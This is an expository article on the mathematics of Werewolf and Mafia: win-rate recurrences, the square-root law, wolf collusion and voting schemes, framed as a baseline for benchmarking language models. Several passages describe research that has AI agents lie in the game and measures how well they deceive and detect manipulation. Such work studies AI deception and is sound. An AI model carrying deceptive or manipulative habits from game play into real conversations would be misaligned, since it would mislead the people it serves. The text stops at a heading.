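# Measuring AI strategic reasoning against the game theory of Werewolf and Mafia

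## The game, its rules and the idea of a theoretical baseline

Werewolf, also called Mafia, is a party game of hidden roles. A few players are secretly wolves and know who the other wolves are. Everyone else belongs to the village and starts knowing only their own role. The wolves kill a villager each night, the whole group votes somebody out each day, and play continues until one side wins. Players talk, accuse, lie and vote, with hardly any equipment beyond a few cards. Researchers now also have large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play the game, because wolves win by deceiving the others and villagers win by seeing through the deception. Mathematicians studied the game earlier and have worked out exactly how often each side should win in simple versions.

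In an example game, eight friends sit in a circle and a ninth, the moderator, runs the game without taking a side. The moderator deals the cards. Boris and Hana draw wolves. Carmen draws the seer, a village player who secretly learns each night whether one chosen player is a wolf. Anna, Dev, Edith, Femi and Gus are ordinary villagers. At night everyone shuts their eyes. The wolves open theirs, recognise each other and silently point at Anna. Then Carmen opens hers and points at Gus, and the moderator signals that Gus is no wolf. In the morning Anna turns up her card and may not speak again.

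That leaves seven players, two of them wolves. This state is written (7, 2), where (n, m) means that n players are alive at the start of a day and m of them are wolves. Dev thinks Edith has been too quiet. Boris and Hana readily agree, Femi goes along, and their four votes out of seven eliminate Edith, whose card shows that she was a villager. That night the wolves kill Femi, and Carmen checks Boris and learns that he is a wolf. The state is now (5, 2), and one more mistake will lose the game, so Carmen says that she is the seer, that Gus is not a wolf and that Boris is. Boris responds with a counterclaim, a wolf's false claim to be the seer made against the real one. Dev and Gus believe Carmen. Hana sees how the vote is going and votes against Boris, her fellow wolf.

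With Boris gone, Hana kills Carmen that night, and the last day opens at (3, 1). Gus is in the clear, so Dev and Hana accuse each other and Gus has to choose. He remembers that Hana voted against Boris, so he picks Dev, who was a villager. That leaves one wolf and one villager. These friends play by the parity rule, under which the wolves win as soon as they are at least half of the survivors, so Hana wins.

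Dmitry Davidoff invented the game in 1986, while studying psychology at Moscow University and teaching the subject to high-school pupils. In an email reprinted in *A Mind Game* (Plotkin, 2010), he explains that he had asked a couple of pupils to agree in the hall on a secret topic, which the class then had to guess from the discussion. While watching, he realised that the bigger secret was who was in on the agreement. The game spread through the university's dormitories and the student summer camps, and later, according to Boing Boing (2014), through colleges, conferences and conventions elsewhere. Andrew Plotkin, an interactive-fiction enthusiast, learned it as Mafia at a puzzlers' convention in 1997 and changed the theme to werewolves, which he thought would be "niftier" than gangsters. Under either name, it is what *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (Yao, 2008) calls a game "between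 informed minority and uninformed majority".

### Strategies and beliefs

A best response is the strategy that does best against what the other players are actually doing. If a village always votes out whoever spoke least, the wolves' best response is to talk more. If the village notices and starts voting out whoever spoke most, the wolves should talk less. Wolves can learn any fixed habit of this sort and use it to avoid being voted out.

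A village can avoid having a habit by using a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with set probabilities. Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, describes one that people could carry out. Every player names a number from 1 to n, and the remainder when the sum is divided by n determines who is eliminated, with zero standing for player n. If five players name 3, 5, 1, 4 and 4, the sum is 17, the remainder is 2, and player two is eliminated. If everyone names a number at the same moment, a single villager choosing at random makes the result random, whatever the wolves say. The villagers can enforce the result by voting for it as long as they are in the majority.

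In a game without a seer, the village can't do better than eliminating players by lottery if the wolves play well. Under any cleverer voting scheme, the wolves could behave exactly as villagers would, so the vote would eliminate a wolf no more often than a random draw would. The wolves can't do better either, because the majority can always force the lottery. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) had already made this argument formally in *Mafia*. The result is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone (nor can either side, if each is treated as a unit).

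The argument holds only if players' behaviour reveals nothing about their roles. In the model, as Migdał remarks, nobody turns red under accusation. If wolves do blush, the village's best response is to vote for the players who blush, and a village that keeps voting at random loses games it could have won. The equilibrium therefore guarantees the village a minimum chance of winning, but it may be a poor guide to what a good player should do at a particular table.

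The other skill the game requires is updating beliefs on evidence, such as a blush or a slip in someone's story. A player starts with a probability that someone is a wolf and adjusts it according to how much more likely the evidence would be from a wolf than from a villager. Huang and Xiao (2026) provide example figures in *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, for which they ran thousands of games among agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In the agents' first games with open discussion, 91% of villagers announced their role, but only 30% of wolves did.

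Now put a villager at a (7, 2) table where everyone behaves at those rates. Two of the six others are wolves, so before anyone speaks each of them is a wolf with probability one third. A neighbour says nothing about their role. Wolves do that 70% of the time and villagers 9%, so the probability becomes

(1/3 × 0.70) / (1/3 × 0.70 + 2/3 × 0.09) ≈ 0.80.

If the neighbour had announced a role, the same calculation would have given about 0.14. That is a large change from one remark, and the agents' votes reflected something like it, finding wolves at three times the chance rate on the first day. But the evidence depended on the villagers' habit of announcing roles. Huang and Xiao had their agents rewrite private strategy notes after every game, and within two rounds of rewriting the villagers stopped announcing and the cue faded. A villager still using the old percentages would then have drawn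 confident but wrong conclusions.

### Why anyone wants a calculated figure

Several leaderboards rank language models at Werewolf. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced in February that Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle were adding the game to their public arena, partly to test how well models detect and produce manipulation. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* ranks seven models after ten matches between each pair.

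Foaster's ranking uses Elo, the chess rating system, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Only the gaps matter, so adding 500 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own chess ratings in *Game Arena*, the technical report on the Kaggle platform, and set the weakest model's rating to zero. For chess, they can partly solve the problem by playing the models against Stockfish, a conventional chess program whose strength at various settings is roughly known. Werewolf has no equivalent program. For that game, the report estimates each model's skill in each role from about 31,000 games, because a raw win rate mixes skill with the luck of the deal. This is an improvement, but the estimates still come from games among the competing models. Redundant data can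 also bias Elo ratings, according to *Re-Evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

A leaderboard has a top model even if every model on it votes no better than chance, whereas a calculated win rate doesn't depend on which other models were tested. The simplest such rate is the random-elimination baseline, which is the wolves' probability of winning when each day's vote removes a player chosen uniformly at random. For the eight friends above, *Werewolf Statistics* (Plotkin, 1997) reports simulations that put it at about 77%, which leaves the village 23%. If language models play by the same rules and their village wins 40% of a long run of games, either the villagers are finding wolves or the wolves are giving themselves away. If the village wins only 10%, something is directing the votes towards villagers.

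The baseline is a reference point for comparison, not a forecast. Plotkin warned that his figures described villagers who were "entirely stupid" and ignored the seer, and that real villages would do better. Huang and Xiao treat their baseline as a fixed reference and say that it does not predict how agents would play without talking. When they silenced the agents, the village's votes found wolves less often than the baseline's random choice would in six of the nine combinations of group size and wolf count they tried.

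A model's results can be compared with theory, with human play or with the results of other models. Human results often differ widely from theory. A writer at Econlib puts the village's chance of winning under random elimination at 39.5%, but the village won all six games he played. Comparisons with people can also use measures other than win rates. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) uses a language model to read transcripts of games, some played by models and some by humans, and try to name the two wolves. The paper treats less accurate guesses as a sign of better deception by the players. Leaderboards compare models with one another.

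### Rules that change the figure

A baseline is useful only if the games follow the rules used to calculate it, and Werewolf has no official rulebook. Even Davidoff's original game differs a good deal from what most people now play. According to Plotkin, players could eliminate any number of people in a day, eliminated players kept their roles secret, and there was no moderator or seer. *Variants of Mafia Rules* adds that the wolves chose their victim independently and killed only if they all chose the same person.

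The main choices in four published sets of rules look like this.

| Rule | Braverman and colleagues | Migdał | Plotkin | Huang and Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves win when | no villagers remain | no villagers remain | they are at least half of the survivors | they outnumber the villagers |
| First phase | day | day | night | day |
| Role shown after a vote | yes | yes | yes | yes, the next day |
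| Tied vote | random choice among the tied | random choice among the tied | voting goes on until there is a majority | random choice among the tied |
| Special roles | none, or one or more seers | none | one seer | none, or a seer in some games |
| Voting | open, in a fixed order | order not specified | open | simultaneous |

The rule for ending the game matters most in small groups. If four players, one of them a wolf, begin with a day and vote at random, they eliminate the wolf a quarter of the time. Otherwise they eliminate a villager and the wolf kills another at night, leaving one villager and one wolf. Under the parity rule, the wolf then wins, so the village's chance of winning is 25%. If play continues until only one side remains, the two vote for each other and a coin toss breaks the tie, which raises the village's chance to 62.5%. The chance is also 62.5% if wolves must outnumber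 villagers to win, because the final pair still plays on.

Starting at night changes the figure again. The wolf kills one of the four players before anybody votes, the remaining three get only one vote that matters, and the village wins a third of the time under either ending. The extra killing therefore raises the village's chance from 25% to 33% under the parity rule, but nearly halves it under the other ending.

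The rule for tied votes can cancel the effect of the choice of ending. The village's 62.5% chance of winning assumes that a coin toss settles the vote between the last villager and the last wolf, which Yao also counts as one half. Some groups spare everyone when the vote is tied. The wolf then survives the day and kills the last villager that night, so the village's chance falls back to 25%.

Revealing dead players' roles does not change the random-elimination baseline, because random voters ignore what they learn, but it matters a great deal to players who use the information. *Suggested Setups for Werewolf*, on the site werewolv.es, recommends about three villagers per wolf when roles are revealed at death, and four or even five when they stay hidden. Revealing roles also matters in calculations that include a seer, because in the village strategy that Braverman and colleagues work out,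 the seer's death proves to the others that the seer's information was genuine.

Special roles change the mathematics more than any other choice. Braverman and colleagues show that without a seer, the two sides are roughly matched when the number of wolves is on the order of the square root of the number of players. With one seer, the wolves must be a fixed share of the whole group to match the other side. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use eight players, with two wolves, a seer, a doctor and four ordinary villagers, so a baseline for eight players without a seer or doctor doesn't describe their game.

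The order in which players commit themselves also matters. The village's lottery still works with an open vote, but it fails if players announce their numbers in turn, because a wolf who speaks last can pick the number that makes the sum select a villager. If the village holds no lottery and players simply vote one after another, a wolf voting near the end can see which villager is closest to elimination and add the deciding vote. The Kaggle software lets researchers switch between sequential and simultaneous voting, so any report of a win rate should state that setting along with the number of players and wolves.

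## Calculating the win rate when nobody has special powers

The simplest game has only ordinary villagers and wolves. It opens with a day, every vote removes a player at random, the wolves kill a villager every night, and the parity rule decides when they have won. One day and one night always remove two players. If the vote removes a villager, the state (n, m) becomes (n − 2, m), and if it removes a wolf, the state becomes (n − 2, m − 1). So anyone who knows the wolves' chances in those two smaller states can get their chance in the larger one by taking a weighted average. Writing w(n, m) for the probability that the wolves win from (n, m),

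w(n, m) = ((n − m)/n) × w(n − 2, m) + (m/n) × w(n − 2, m − 1).

The first fraction is the chance that a random vote removes a villager, and the second is the chance that it removes a wolf. The calculation stops when the game is over, with w = 0 if no wolves are left (m = 0) and w = 1 under the parity rule if n ≤ 2m.

A formula that builds each value from smaller cases in this way is called a recurrence. Yao published this one in 2008 and Migdał used it in 2010, both for games that continue past parity. *Vote-Left* (Knight, 2026) adapts it to the parity rule in order to study *The Traitors*, a television series based on the game.

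For seven players and two wolves the whole calculation takes four lines:

w(3, 1) = 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3

w(5, 1) = 4/5 × 2/3 + 1/5 × 0 = 8/15

w(5, 2) = 3/5 × 1 + 2/5 × 2/3 = 13/15

w(7, 2) = 5/7 × 13/15 + 2/7 × 8/15 = 27/35, or 77.1%.

The third line uses 1 for voting out a villager at (5, 2), because that leaves two wolves and two villagers, which is parity. It uses the 2/3 from the first line for voting out a wolf, because losing a villager overnight then leads to (3, 1).

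An eight-player game that opens with a night reaches (7, 2) by the first vote, which gives the 77% for the eight friends. Plotkin's *Werewolf Statistics* lists that game under nine players because he counts the moderator. Published figures often need this sort of conversion. Wang (2024), in *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game*, counts the players before the night's killing, so Plotkin's nine players, Wang's eight and Knight's seven are all the same game. Using the wrong line can easily cause an error larger than the difference between two language models.

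### Why one more villager can help the wolves

The recurrence gives these values for the wolves' chance of winning under the parity rule, with n counted at the start of a day.

| Players (n) | One wolf | Two wolves | Three wolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53.3% | 86.7% | 100% |
| 6 | 62.5% | 91.7% | 100% |
| 7 | 45.7% | 77.1% | 94.3% |
| 8 | 54.7% | 84.4% | 96.9% |
| 9 | 40.6% | 70.2% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 49.2% | 78.4% | 93.1% |
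| 11 | 36.9% | 64.8% | 83.5% |
| 12 | 45.1% | 73.6% | 89.5% |

In each column, where the number of wolves is fixed, adding two villagers improves the village's chances, but adding one at a time makes them alternately fall and rise. With two wolves, adding a villager to a seven-player game raises the wolves' chance of winning from 77.1% to 84.4% (exactly 27/32), and adding another lowers it to 70.2%. The effect is large enough that, as Plotkin noticed, a two-wolf village with 14 people at the first vote does barely better than one with nine.

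The villagers' lead, which is the number of villagers minus the number of wolves, shows why. When the village votes out one of its own, the lead falls by two, because the wolves kill another villager that night. Voting out a wolf raises the lead by one, and the night kill brings it back to where it was. The lead therefore shrinks over a full day and night only if the village votes out a villager, and under the parity rule the wolves win once it reaches zero.

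At (7, 2) the lead is three. One mistake reduces it to one, and a second loses the village the game. At (8, 2) the lead is four, which two mistakes reduce to zero, so the village still loses on its second mistake. The extra villager also makes each vote less likely to find a wolf. The first vote succeeds with probability 2/8 instead of 2/7, and the later votes also have lower chances of success. Wang explains the zigzag in much the same way, saying that the extra player lowers the chance of success in each round without adding another round of voting.

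Plotkin's explanation was that games of the unfavourable kind always end with a killing at night, which can only help the wolves, whereas a final vote might help either side. He also found these games less enjoyable, and in *A Mind Game* he calls the night-time ending "anticlimactic" because everybody knows at sunset that the game will be over by dawn.

These results depend on when the game ends. Migdał's rules let play continue at parity, so the village, with its lead of four at (8, 2), loses only after a third mistake. This lowers the werewolves' win rate there from 84.4% to 35/64, or 54.7%. Their win rate at (7, 2) is still 77.1%, because an odd number of players, falling by two each round, can never be split equally at the start of a day. Starting with an even number of players hurts the village under the parity rule but helps it under Migdał's.

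Migdał gives a counterintuitive example in which adding villagers helps the wolf. With four players, one of them a wolf, the wolf wins 37.5% of the time under his rules. Adding five villagers raises the wolf's chance of winning to 40.6%.

The 54.7% also assumes that when the sides are equal, the wolves let the random draw stand, and Wang points out that they needn't. Suppose two wolves and two villagers remain and the village's lottery picks a wolf. Both wolves can vote for a villager instead, which ties the vote and leaves the result to a coin toss. Doing this whenever it helps raises their chance of winning at (4, 2) from 3/4 to 7/8, and putting that value into the recurrence raises their chance at (8, 2) from 54.7% to 60.9%. The parity rule avoids the problem by ending the game before such a vote can happen.

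A trial designer can most easily avoid this problem by having an odd number of players alive at the first vote. Knight notes that the two endings then give the same win rate, so a mistake about which one the game software uses won't affect the random-elimination baseline. If the number has to be even, the designer needs to check which ending the code uses, because the two win rates differ by 30 percentage points at (8, 2). Knight has also released backstab, a program library that calculates exact values. To check the recurrences, Knight simulated half a million games for each combination of group size, wolf count and playing strategy, and every simulated win rate was within 0.17 percentage points of the exact one.

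### One wolf among many villagers

With one wolf, the recurrence collapses into a simple product. The wolf wins only if every vote removes a villager, so for an odd number of players

w(n, 1) = (n − 1)/n × (n − 3)/(n − 2) × … × 2/3.

With one wolf and seven players, the wolf's chance of winning is 6/7 × 4/5 × 2/3 = 16/35, or 45.7%. When the number of players is even, the product ends at 3/4 under the parity rule, while Migdał's rule adds a factor of 1/2 for the coin toss between the last two players. A lone wolf's chance is therefore exactly twice as high under the parity rule as under Migdał's for any even number of players.

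Migdał writes the product as (n − 1)!!/n!!, where the double factorial n!! multiplies every second whole number from n down, as in 7!! = 7 × 5 × 3 × 1. This formula holds for both even and odd n under his rules, but under the parity rule the result must be doubled when n is even.

The wolf's chance of winning falls slowly as the group grows. Migdał smooths out the zigzag by taking the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the values for two neighbouring group sizes, which is exactly 1/√n, where n is the larger size. For seven and eight players under his rules, the values are 16/35 and 35/128, and their product is 1/8. A village must therefore become roughly four times as large to halve a lone wolf's chance of surviving. A hundred people voting at random against a single wolf still lose about 8% of the time under Migdał's rules and 16% under the parity rule.

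### The square-root law

If one wolf's chance of winning is around 1/√n, a few wolves might have a few times that chance, and the sides might be evenly matched when the number of wolves is some fraction of √n. Braverman and colleagues proved a result of this kind for large groups. Their argument uses the quantity M(M − 1)/R, where M is the number of wolves and R is the number of players. The expected value of this quantity stays constant throughout the game.

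This is easy to check at (7, 2), where the quantity is 2 × 1/7 = 2/7. After a day and a night, there is a 5/7 chance that both wolves are alive among five players, which makes it 2/5, and a 2/7 chance that one wolf is left, which makes it zero. The average is 5/7 × 2/5 = 2/7, the value it started with. In general, a vote removes a wolf with probability M/R, so the expected value after one round is

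(M/R) × (M − 1)(M − 2)/(R − 2) + ((R − M)/R) × M(M − 1)/(R − 2).

Factoring out M(M − 1)/(R(R − 2)) leaves (M − 2) + (R − M) = R − 2, so the expression reduces to M(M − 1)/R. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. Like a gambler's money in a fair game, it goes up and down but on average stays the same.

With a million players and a thousand wolves, M is the square root of R and the quantity starts very close to 1. For the wolves to reach parity while at least 100 players are alive, it would have to rise to at least 24.5, since 50 wolves among 100 players give 50 × 49/100. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 24.5 in at most about 4% of games. The village therefore nearly always reaches a small endgame, which it may win by luck.

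This half of the proof limits the wolves' chance of winning. To show that the wolves also have a real chance, Braverman and colleagues construct a more complicated quantity that tends to grow during the game. The full theorem covers games with η√R wolves, where η is a fixed multiple. Once R is large enough, the wolves' chance of winning stays between two limits that depend on η but not on R, and both lie strictly between 0 and 1. The chance approaches certainty as η becomes large and zero as η becomes small.

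The square root appears because each round brings two deaths, and a wolf can die only in the one the village chooses. The wolves therefore die out more slowly than everybody else. Migdał calculates that in a large group, the average number of wolves falls in proportion to the square root of the number of survivors. By the time three quarters of the players are dead, half of the wolves are still alive on average, and their share of the group has doubled.

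To find where the sides are even, Braverman and colleagues simulated 2,000 games at each of many combinations of R and M. The break-even number of wolves closely followed 0.643√R, which is about 64 wolves among 10,000 players, or fewer than one in 150. They also plotted M(M − 1)/R over three games with a million players and a thousand wolves. The value barely changed for most of the half-million rounds and became erratic only near the end. The result therefore depends on a small number of late votes even in a very large game, so the rule for ending the game matters at any size.

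### Yao's objection

Yao accepted the square-root law but argued that the theorem didn't establish it. Yao's argument uses an invented formula for the wolves' chance, M/(R + M), and gives lower and upper limits for it that seem to meet all the theorem's conditions. But under this formula, the wolves have a reasonable chance only when their number is proportional to the size of the whole group, so the conditions apparently aren't enough to prove a square-root law.

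The counterexample doesn't work against the theorem as Braverman and colleagues stated it, because Yao's limits change with R and the theorem requires fixed limits that hold for every sufficiently large R. With √R wolves, the invented formula gives them about a 9% chance of winning among 100 players and 1% among 10,000. That chance keeps falling as R grows, so it eventually drops below any fixed lower limit. Yao also argues that the theorem's upper limit can't exist, because if η is at least √R, everybody is a wolf and the wolves are certain to win. But the theorem fixes η before R grows, so this can't happen once R is large enough.

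Yao's repair is a pair of explicit limits on the wolves' chance. In the notation used here they are

(√(2k − 2)/k) × m/√n ≤ w(n, m) ≤ R^0.01 × m/√n,

where k is any number at least as large as m, and R is any number at least as large as n. Explicit limits would be more useful than the original theorem, which only says that limits exist. Unfortunately the upper one is wrong for small games. With two villagers and one wolf it comes to about 0.58, and the true value is 2/3. The lower one gets weaker as games get larger: for a thousand wolves among a million players it guarantees them only 4.5%, and with √n wolves it goes on shrinking towards zero. A limit that shrinks to zero can't show that the two sides stay comparable, so the original theorem remains the better support for the law.

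Braverman and colleagues also conjectured that if d of every r rounds are votes, the break-even number of wolves grows as R raised to the power d/r, which is the square root of R when days and nights alternate. Yao offers a proof of this too, but its recurrence treats the d votes in a cycle as a single draw that removes either d wolves or d villagers. This matches the ordinary game when each cycle has one vote, but with two or more it omits the cycles in which the village votes out both wolves and villagers.

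### An exact formula, and a table of eight

Yao thought a direct formula for w(n, m) would be hard to find even for a handful of wolves. Migdał found one for any number of them:

w(n, m) = 1 − Σ (−1)^i × C(m, i) × (n − i)!! / (n!! × (p − i)!!).

The sum runs over i from 0 to m. C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i wolves from m, and p is 1 when n is odd and 0 when n is even. Some terms contain double factorials of negative numbers. Applying the rule n!! = n × (n − 2)!! backwards gives (−1)!! = 1 and (−3)!! = −1, and terms with the double factorial of a negative even number vanish.

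With two wolves, as in many of the games that researchers set up for language models, hardly anything of the sum survives. For odd n it reduces to

w(n, 2) = 2 × w(n, 1) − 1/n.

For seven players, that gives 32/35 − 5/35 = 27/35, which matches the value found by hand above. When n is even, two wolves are twice as likely to win as one under Migdał's ending. Under the parity rule, their chance for even n is 2 × w(n, 1) − 2/n, which for eight players is 35/32 − 8/32 = 27/32. Any two-wolf baseline can therefore be calculated from one short product.

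Migdał also uses the exact formula to derive approximations for large groups. The break-even number of wolves is about 0.63√n for even n, close to what Braverman and colleagues simulated, and about 0.40√n for odd n. Migdał warns that the approximation for odd n may not hold, and it is too low for 1,001 players, where it gives between 12 and 13 wolves and the exact formula gives between 15 and 16.

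Chalkdust's *The maths of Mafia* explains Migdał's derivation in plain language, but its version of the exact formula omits the alternating sign and its break-even formula has the wrong exponent. As a result, it gives 3.55 as the fair number of wolves in a 13-player game. The recurrence gives the wolves a 60.5% chance of winning that game with only two wolves, 79% with three and 91% with four.

Even used correctly, the square-root law is a poor guide for groups of ordinary size. For eight players, 0.643√8 is about 1.8, which suggests that two wolves should win slightly more than half the time. That is about right under the ending that Migdał uses, where they win 54.7% of games, but under the parity rule they win 84.4%. For seven players the law gives 1.7, which again suggests a nearly even game with two wolves, but they win 77.1% under both endings. The win rate zigzags by seven or more percentage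 points between neighbouring group sizes, which a smooth curve can't reproduce. One wolf also makes a large difference in a small group. With eight players under the parity rule, adding a second wolf raises the wolves' chance of winning from 54.7% to 84.4%.

The ending rule still matters in larger groups. For 1,000 players, the recurrence gives a break-even number of about 21 wolves if play continues past parity, but between 12 and 13 under the parity rule. The break-even number grows with the square root of the group size in both cases, but with a different constant.

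## What the random baseline assumes about coordination and collusion

The recurrence assumes that each day's vote removes a random player. In a (7, 2) game, with two wolves among seven players, the villagers can't ensure this by each voting for a random name, because the wolves can agree beforehand to vote for the same person. This collusion cuts the village's chance of winning from 22.9% to 10.4%. Before comparing language models with the random-elimination baseline, a researcher therefore has to know whether the models' village had any way to hold a fair draw.

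### The joint lottery

The village can choose a victim at random with a number lottery. Everyone names a number at once, and the remainder after dividing the sum by the number of living players determines the victim. The draw is fair if even one villager chooses at random, because that villager's number makes every remainder equally likely, whatever the other numbers add up to.

But the players have to announce their numbers at the same moment. Braverman and colleagues suggest that a trusted moderator could collect the numbers and show them together, or that players could write them on pads and turn the pads over at once. A missing number counts as zero. They also mention commitment schemes, a cryptographic method in which each player publishes a scrambled version of their number, which they can't change later, and then unlocks it. If the players unlock in turn, a wolf who dislikes the total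 could refuse to unlock their number, so the village also needs to punish refusals. In Wang's version, the villagers treat anyone who breaks the lottery's rules as a wolf and vote them out.

### When wolves can pass for villagers

Choosing whom to eliminate by lottery is the village's best method only as long as the wolves can behave exactly as villagers would. In a game with seven players, two of them wolves, the wolves win 77.1% of the time under the lottery. If they copy the villagers, they win at least that often whatever method the village uses.

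Wolves can copy villagers only if they know what villagers do. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hidden-Role Games* that it therefore matters which side has to fix its strategy first. It wouldn't matter in an ordinary two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, provided that both sides could randomise. But if the wolves had to commit first in a hidden-role game, the villagers could settle on a password that the wolves' strategy didn't include, and the first round of talk would expose every wolf. Carminati and colleagues therefore look for the village's best strategy against wolves who know it and reply as well as they can.

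A trial could accidentally give the villagers a password if one language model plays all of them and a different model plays all the wolves. Any phrasing peculiar to the villagers' model could identify them to each other, if they notice it. The village might then beat the baseline by recognising a writing style rather than by detecting lies.

The villagers' cards must also be indistinguishable. Carminati and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two good players and one bad player talk and then elect one of themselves. The good side wins if the elected player is good. With identical good cards, it can win at most two thirds of the time, because the bad player claims to be good like everyone else. But suppose the two good cards carry different labels, such as "sun" and "moon", which confer no powers, and everyone announces a label. The bad player has to duplicate one of the two or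 say something else, so anyone who is alone in claiming "sun" or "moon" must be good. The good side then wins every time by electing such a player.

### When players speak in turn

In most games between language models, the agents speak one after another, so the last speaker can influence the result of the lottery. If a wolf speaks last every day, the lottery never removes a wolf.

Shuffling the speaking order helps only partly. Suppose the order is random each day, a wolf in last place always steers the draw onto a villager, and the villagers follow the lottery regardless. At (7, 2), the first vote then removes a villager with probability 39/49, or 79.6%, instead of the 71.4% of a fair draw. The wolves' chance of winning the game rises from 77.1% to 88.7%. This manipulation is hard to spot. When the first draw removes a villager and the last speaker is still at the table, that speaker has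 a 41% chance of being a wolf, compared with 33% after a fair draw.

Speaking order can help the uninformed side too. In another of Carminati and colleagues' examples, ten players, one of them a hidden saboteur, each choose heads or tails, and the good side wins only if all ten choices match. If they choose simultaneously after a public discussion, the good side wins one game in 512. If they choose secretly in turn and can talk between choices, it can win at least one in 20. After the first player has chosen, the second publicly names heads or tails and the rest follow. This can work if the saboteur happened to go first, because the saboteur's choice is already fixed. A baseline calculated for simultaneous moves may therefore be too high or too low for a game played in turn.

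### Breaking the lottery at a tie

Even a fair lottery needs a majority to enforce it, so two wolves facing two villagers can force a tied vote instead of letting the lottery remove a wolf. Michael Challis described this all-in vote in a 2023 undergraduate thesis at Pennsylvania State University, and Wang published the same idea in 2024 as "random strategy +".

Wang's example has five players, two of them wolves, but counts them just before a night, so it is (4, 2) in the notation used here. If everyone obeys the lottery, the wolves win at once half the time and otherwise face a coin toss between the last two players, so their chance of winning is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. The all-in vote adds a tie-break before that coin toss, which the wolves win half the time, and this raises their chance to 1/2 + 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 7/8. The villagers learn from the vote who the wolves are, but by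 then they are too few to use the information.

With two wolves and an even number n of players, this raises the wolves' overall chance of winning by exactly 1/(2n). Both wolves survive to (4, 2) with probability 4/n, and their chance of winning from there rises by 1/8. The overall gain is 6.3 percentage points with eight players and 2.5 with twenty, but zero under the parity rule.

Wang also claims that the lottery plus this all-in vote is the only perfect Bayesian equilibrium of the game without a seer. In such an equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response at every point in the game, given their beliefs about the others' roles, which they update by the rules of probability wherever they can. The claim is too strong, and Wang's own algebra gives a counterexample. With three wolves against three villagers, the wolves can go all in immediately, or they can obey the lottery for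 one more day and go all in only if they reach two against two. Both plans win 15/16 of the time, so the wolves have at least two best responses to the same village strategy.

If all the players in a game with one wolf ignore the lottery and vote independently at random, the wolf wins exactly as often as under the lottery. Nobody gains by changing their vote, because the wolf has nobody to collude with and a villager has no reason to prefer one target to another.

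Wang argues that the villagers have no information, so the lottery is their only sensible choice. For the wolves, the proof compares the all-in vote with only two alternatives, obeying the lottery to the end and killing one of their own at night. This is good evidence that the all-in vote beats simple obedience, but it doesn't rule out other equilibria. Carminati and colleagues object more generally to judging team games by whether a lone player can gain by deviating, because a whole team may be playing badly in a way that no member can fix alone.

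### Hiding in random votes

Knight starts from the situation in *The Traitors*, where discussion is open and sequential, so the village can't hold a lottery. The villagers can still each vote for a random name, but nobody can tell those votes from the wolves' chosen ones, so the wolves can put all their votes on one villager undetected. The wolves' chance of winning under these conditions is the collusion baseline.

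At (5, 2), for example, the three villagers each vote at random for one of the four other players, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely combinations, and both wolves vote for the same villager. Because that villager starts with two votes, a wolf leaves for certain only if all three villagers pick the same wolf, which happens in two combinations. In another 14, exactly two villagers pick the same wolf and the third doesn't vote for the wolves' target, so there is a tie and the wolf leaves half the time. The vote therefore removes a wolf with probability (2 + 14/2)/64 = 9/64, or 14.1%, compared with 40% in a fair draw. At (7, 2), the corresponding probabilities are 13.7% and 28.6%.

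This calculation involves no lying or persuasion. Two agents would get the full benefit just by agreeing at night to vote for the lowest-numbered villager.

### Vote-Left

Knight's remedy, called Vote-Left, replaces random votes with predictable ones. The players agree on a circular order, such as seating or alphabetical order, and each votes for the next surviving player in it. Everyone then receives one vote, so all the players tie and the random tie-break picks the victim. The odds are the same as in the lottery, but nobody has to announce a number, and everyone can see if a vote breaks the pattern. The players put anyone who breaks it in a queue and vote them out on the following days.

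In a game with seven seats and wolves in seats three and six, the rule has seat three vote for seat four and seat six vote for seat seven. If seat three votes for seat seven instead, seat seven has two votes and is eliminated. This exposes only one of the wolves, and they kill another villager that night. But the three remaining villagers then all vote for seat three, and the two wolves can't outvote them. After one more night the state is (3, 1), where the wolves win 66.7% of the time. If the wolves had followed the rule and the village had used the best version of Knight's strategy, the wolves' chance of winning would have been 83.3%.

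This punishment works only if there is a next day. Once n is 2m + 2 or less, so that villagers outnumber wolves by at most two, the wolves can divert one vote, kill somebody that night and win before the village can respond. A village that sticks to Vote-Left from then on is certain to lose. It does better to return to random voting, which sometimes beats the wolves' combined vote (14.1% of the time at (5, 2)). *The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (May 2026), Knight's summary for general readers, presents cyclic voting as the villagers' best response without mentioning this exception, but the full analysis, dated November, includes the switch to random voting.

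Knight's exact values for the wolves' chance of winning under the parity rule are as follows.

| How the players vote | (7, 2) | (8, 2) | (15, 2) | (25, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random elimination | 77.1% | 84.4% | 57.0% | 62.5% |
| Villagers vote at random, wolves collude | 89.6% | 92.0% | 71.7% | 90.6% |
| Vote-Left throughout, wolves collude near the end | 94.3% | 95.8% | 75.5% | 78.8% |
| Vote-Left, then random votes near the end, wolves collude near the end | 83.3% | 88.0% | 59.9% | 65.9% |

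With two wolves, Vote-Left throughout is worse for the village than random voting because it gives up the endgame. With three wolves and 25 players, it is better because the threat of punishment works on many more days. The switch brings the village close to the random-elimination baseline in large groups but leaves a gap of about six percentage points at (7, 2), where a single round is enough to reach the endgame.

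Collusion becomes much more powerful as wolves are added. At (22, 4), it cuts the village's chance of winning from 13.6% under random elimination to about 0.1%. Vote-Left with the switch raises it to 11.1%.

Vote-Left also depends on how the software handles ties. If a tied vote eliminates nobody, a village that follows the rule never votes anyone out, and the wolves win by killing the villagers. Knight also notes that if only some villagers follow the rule, the wolves can again hide among those who don't.

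### What Knight proves

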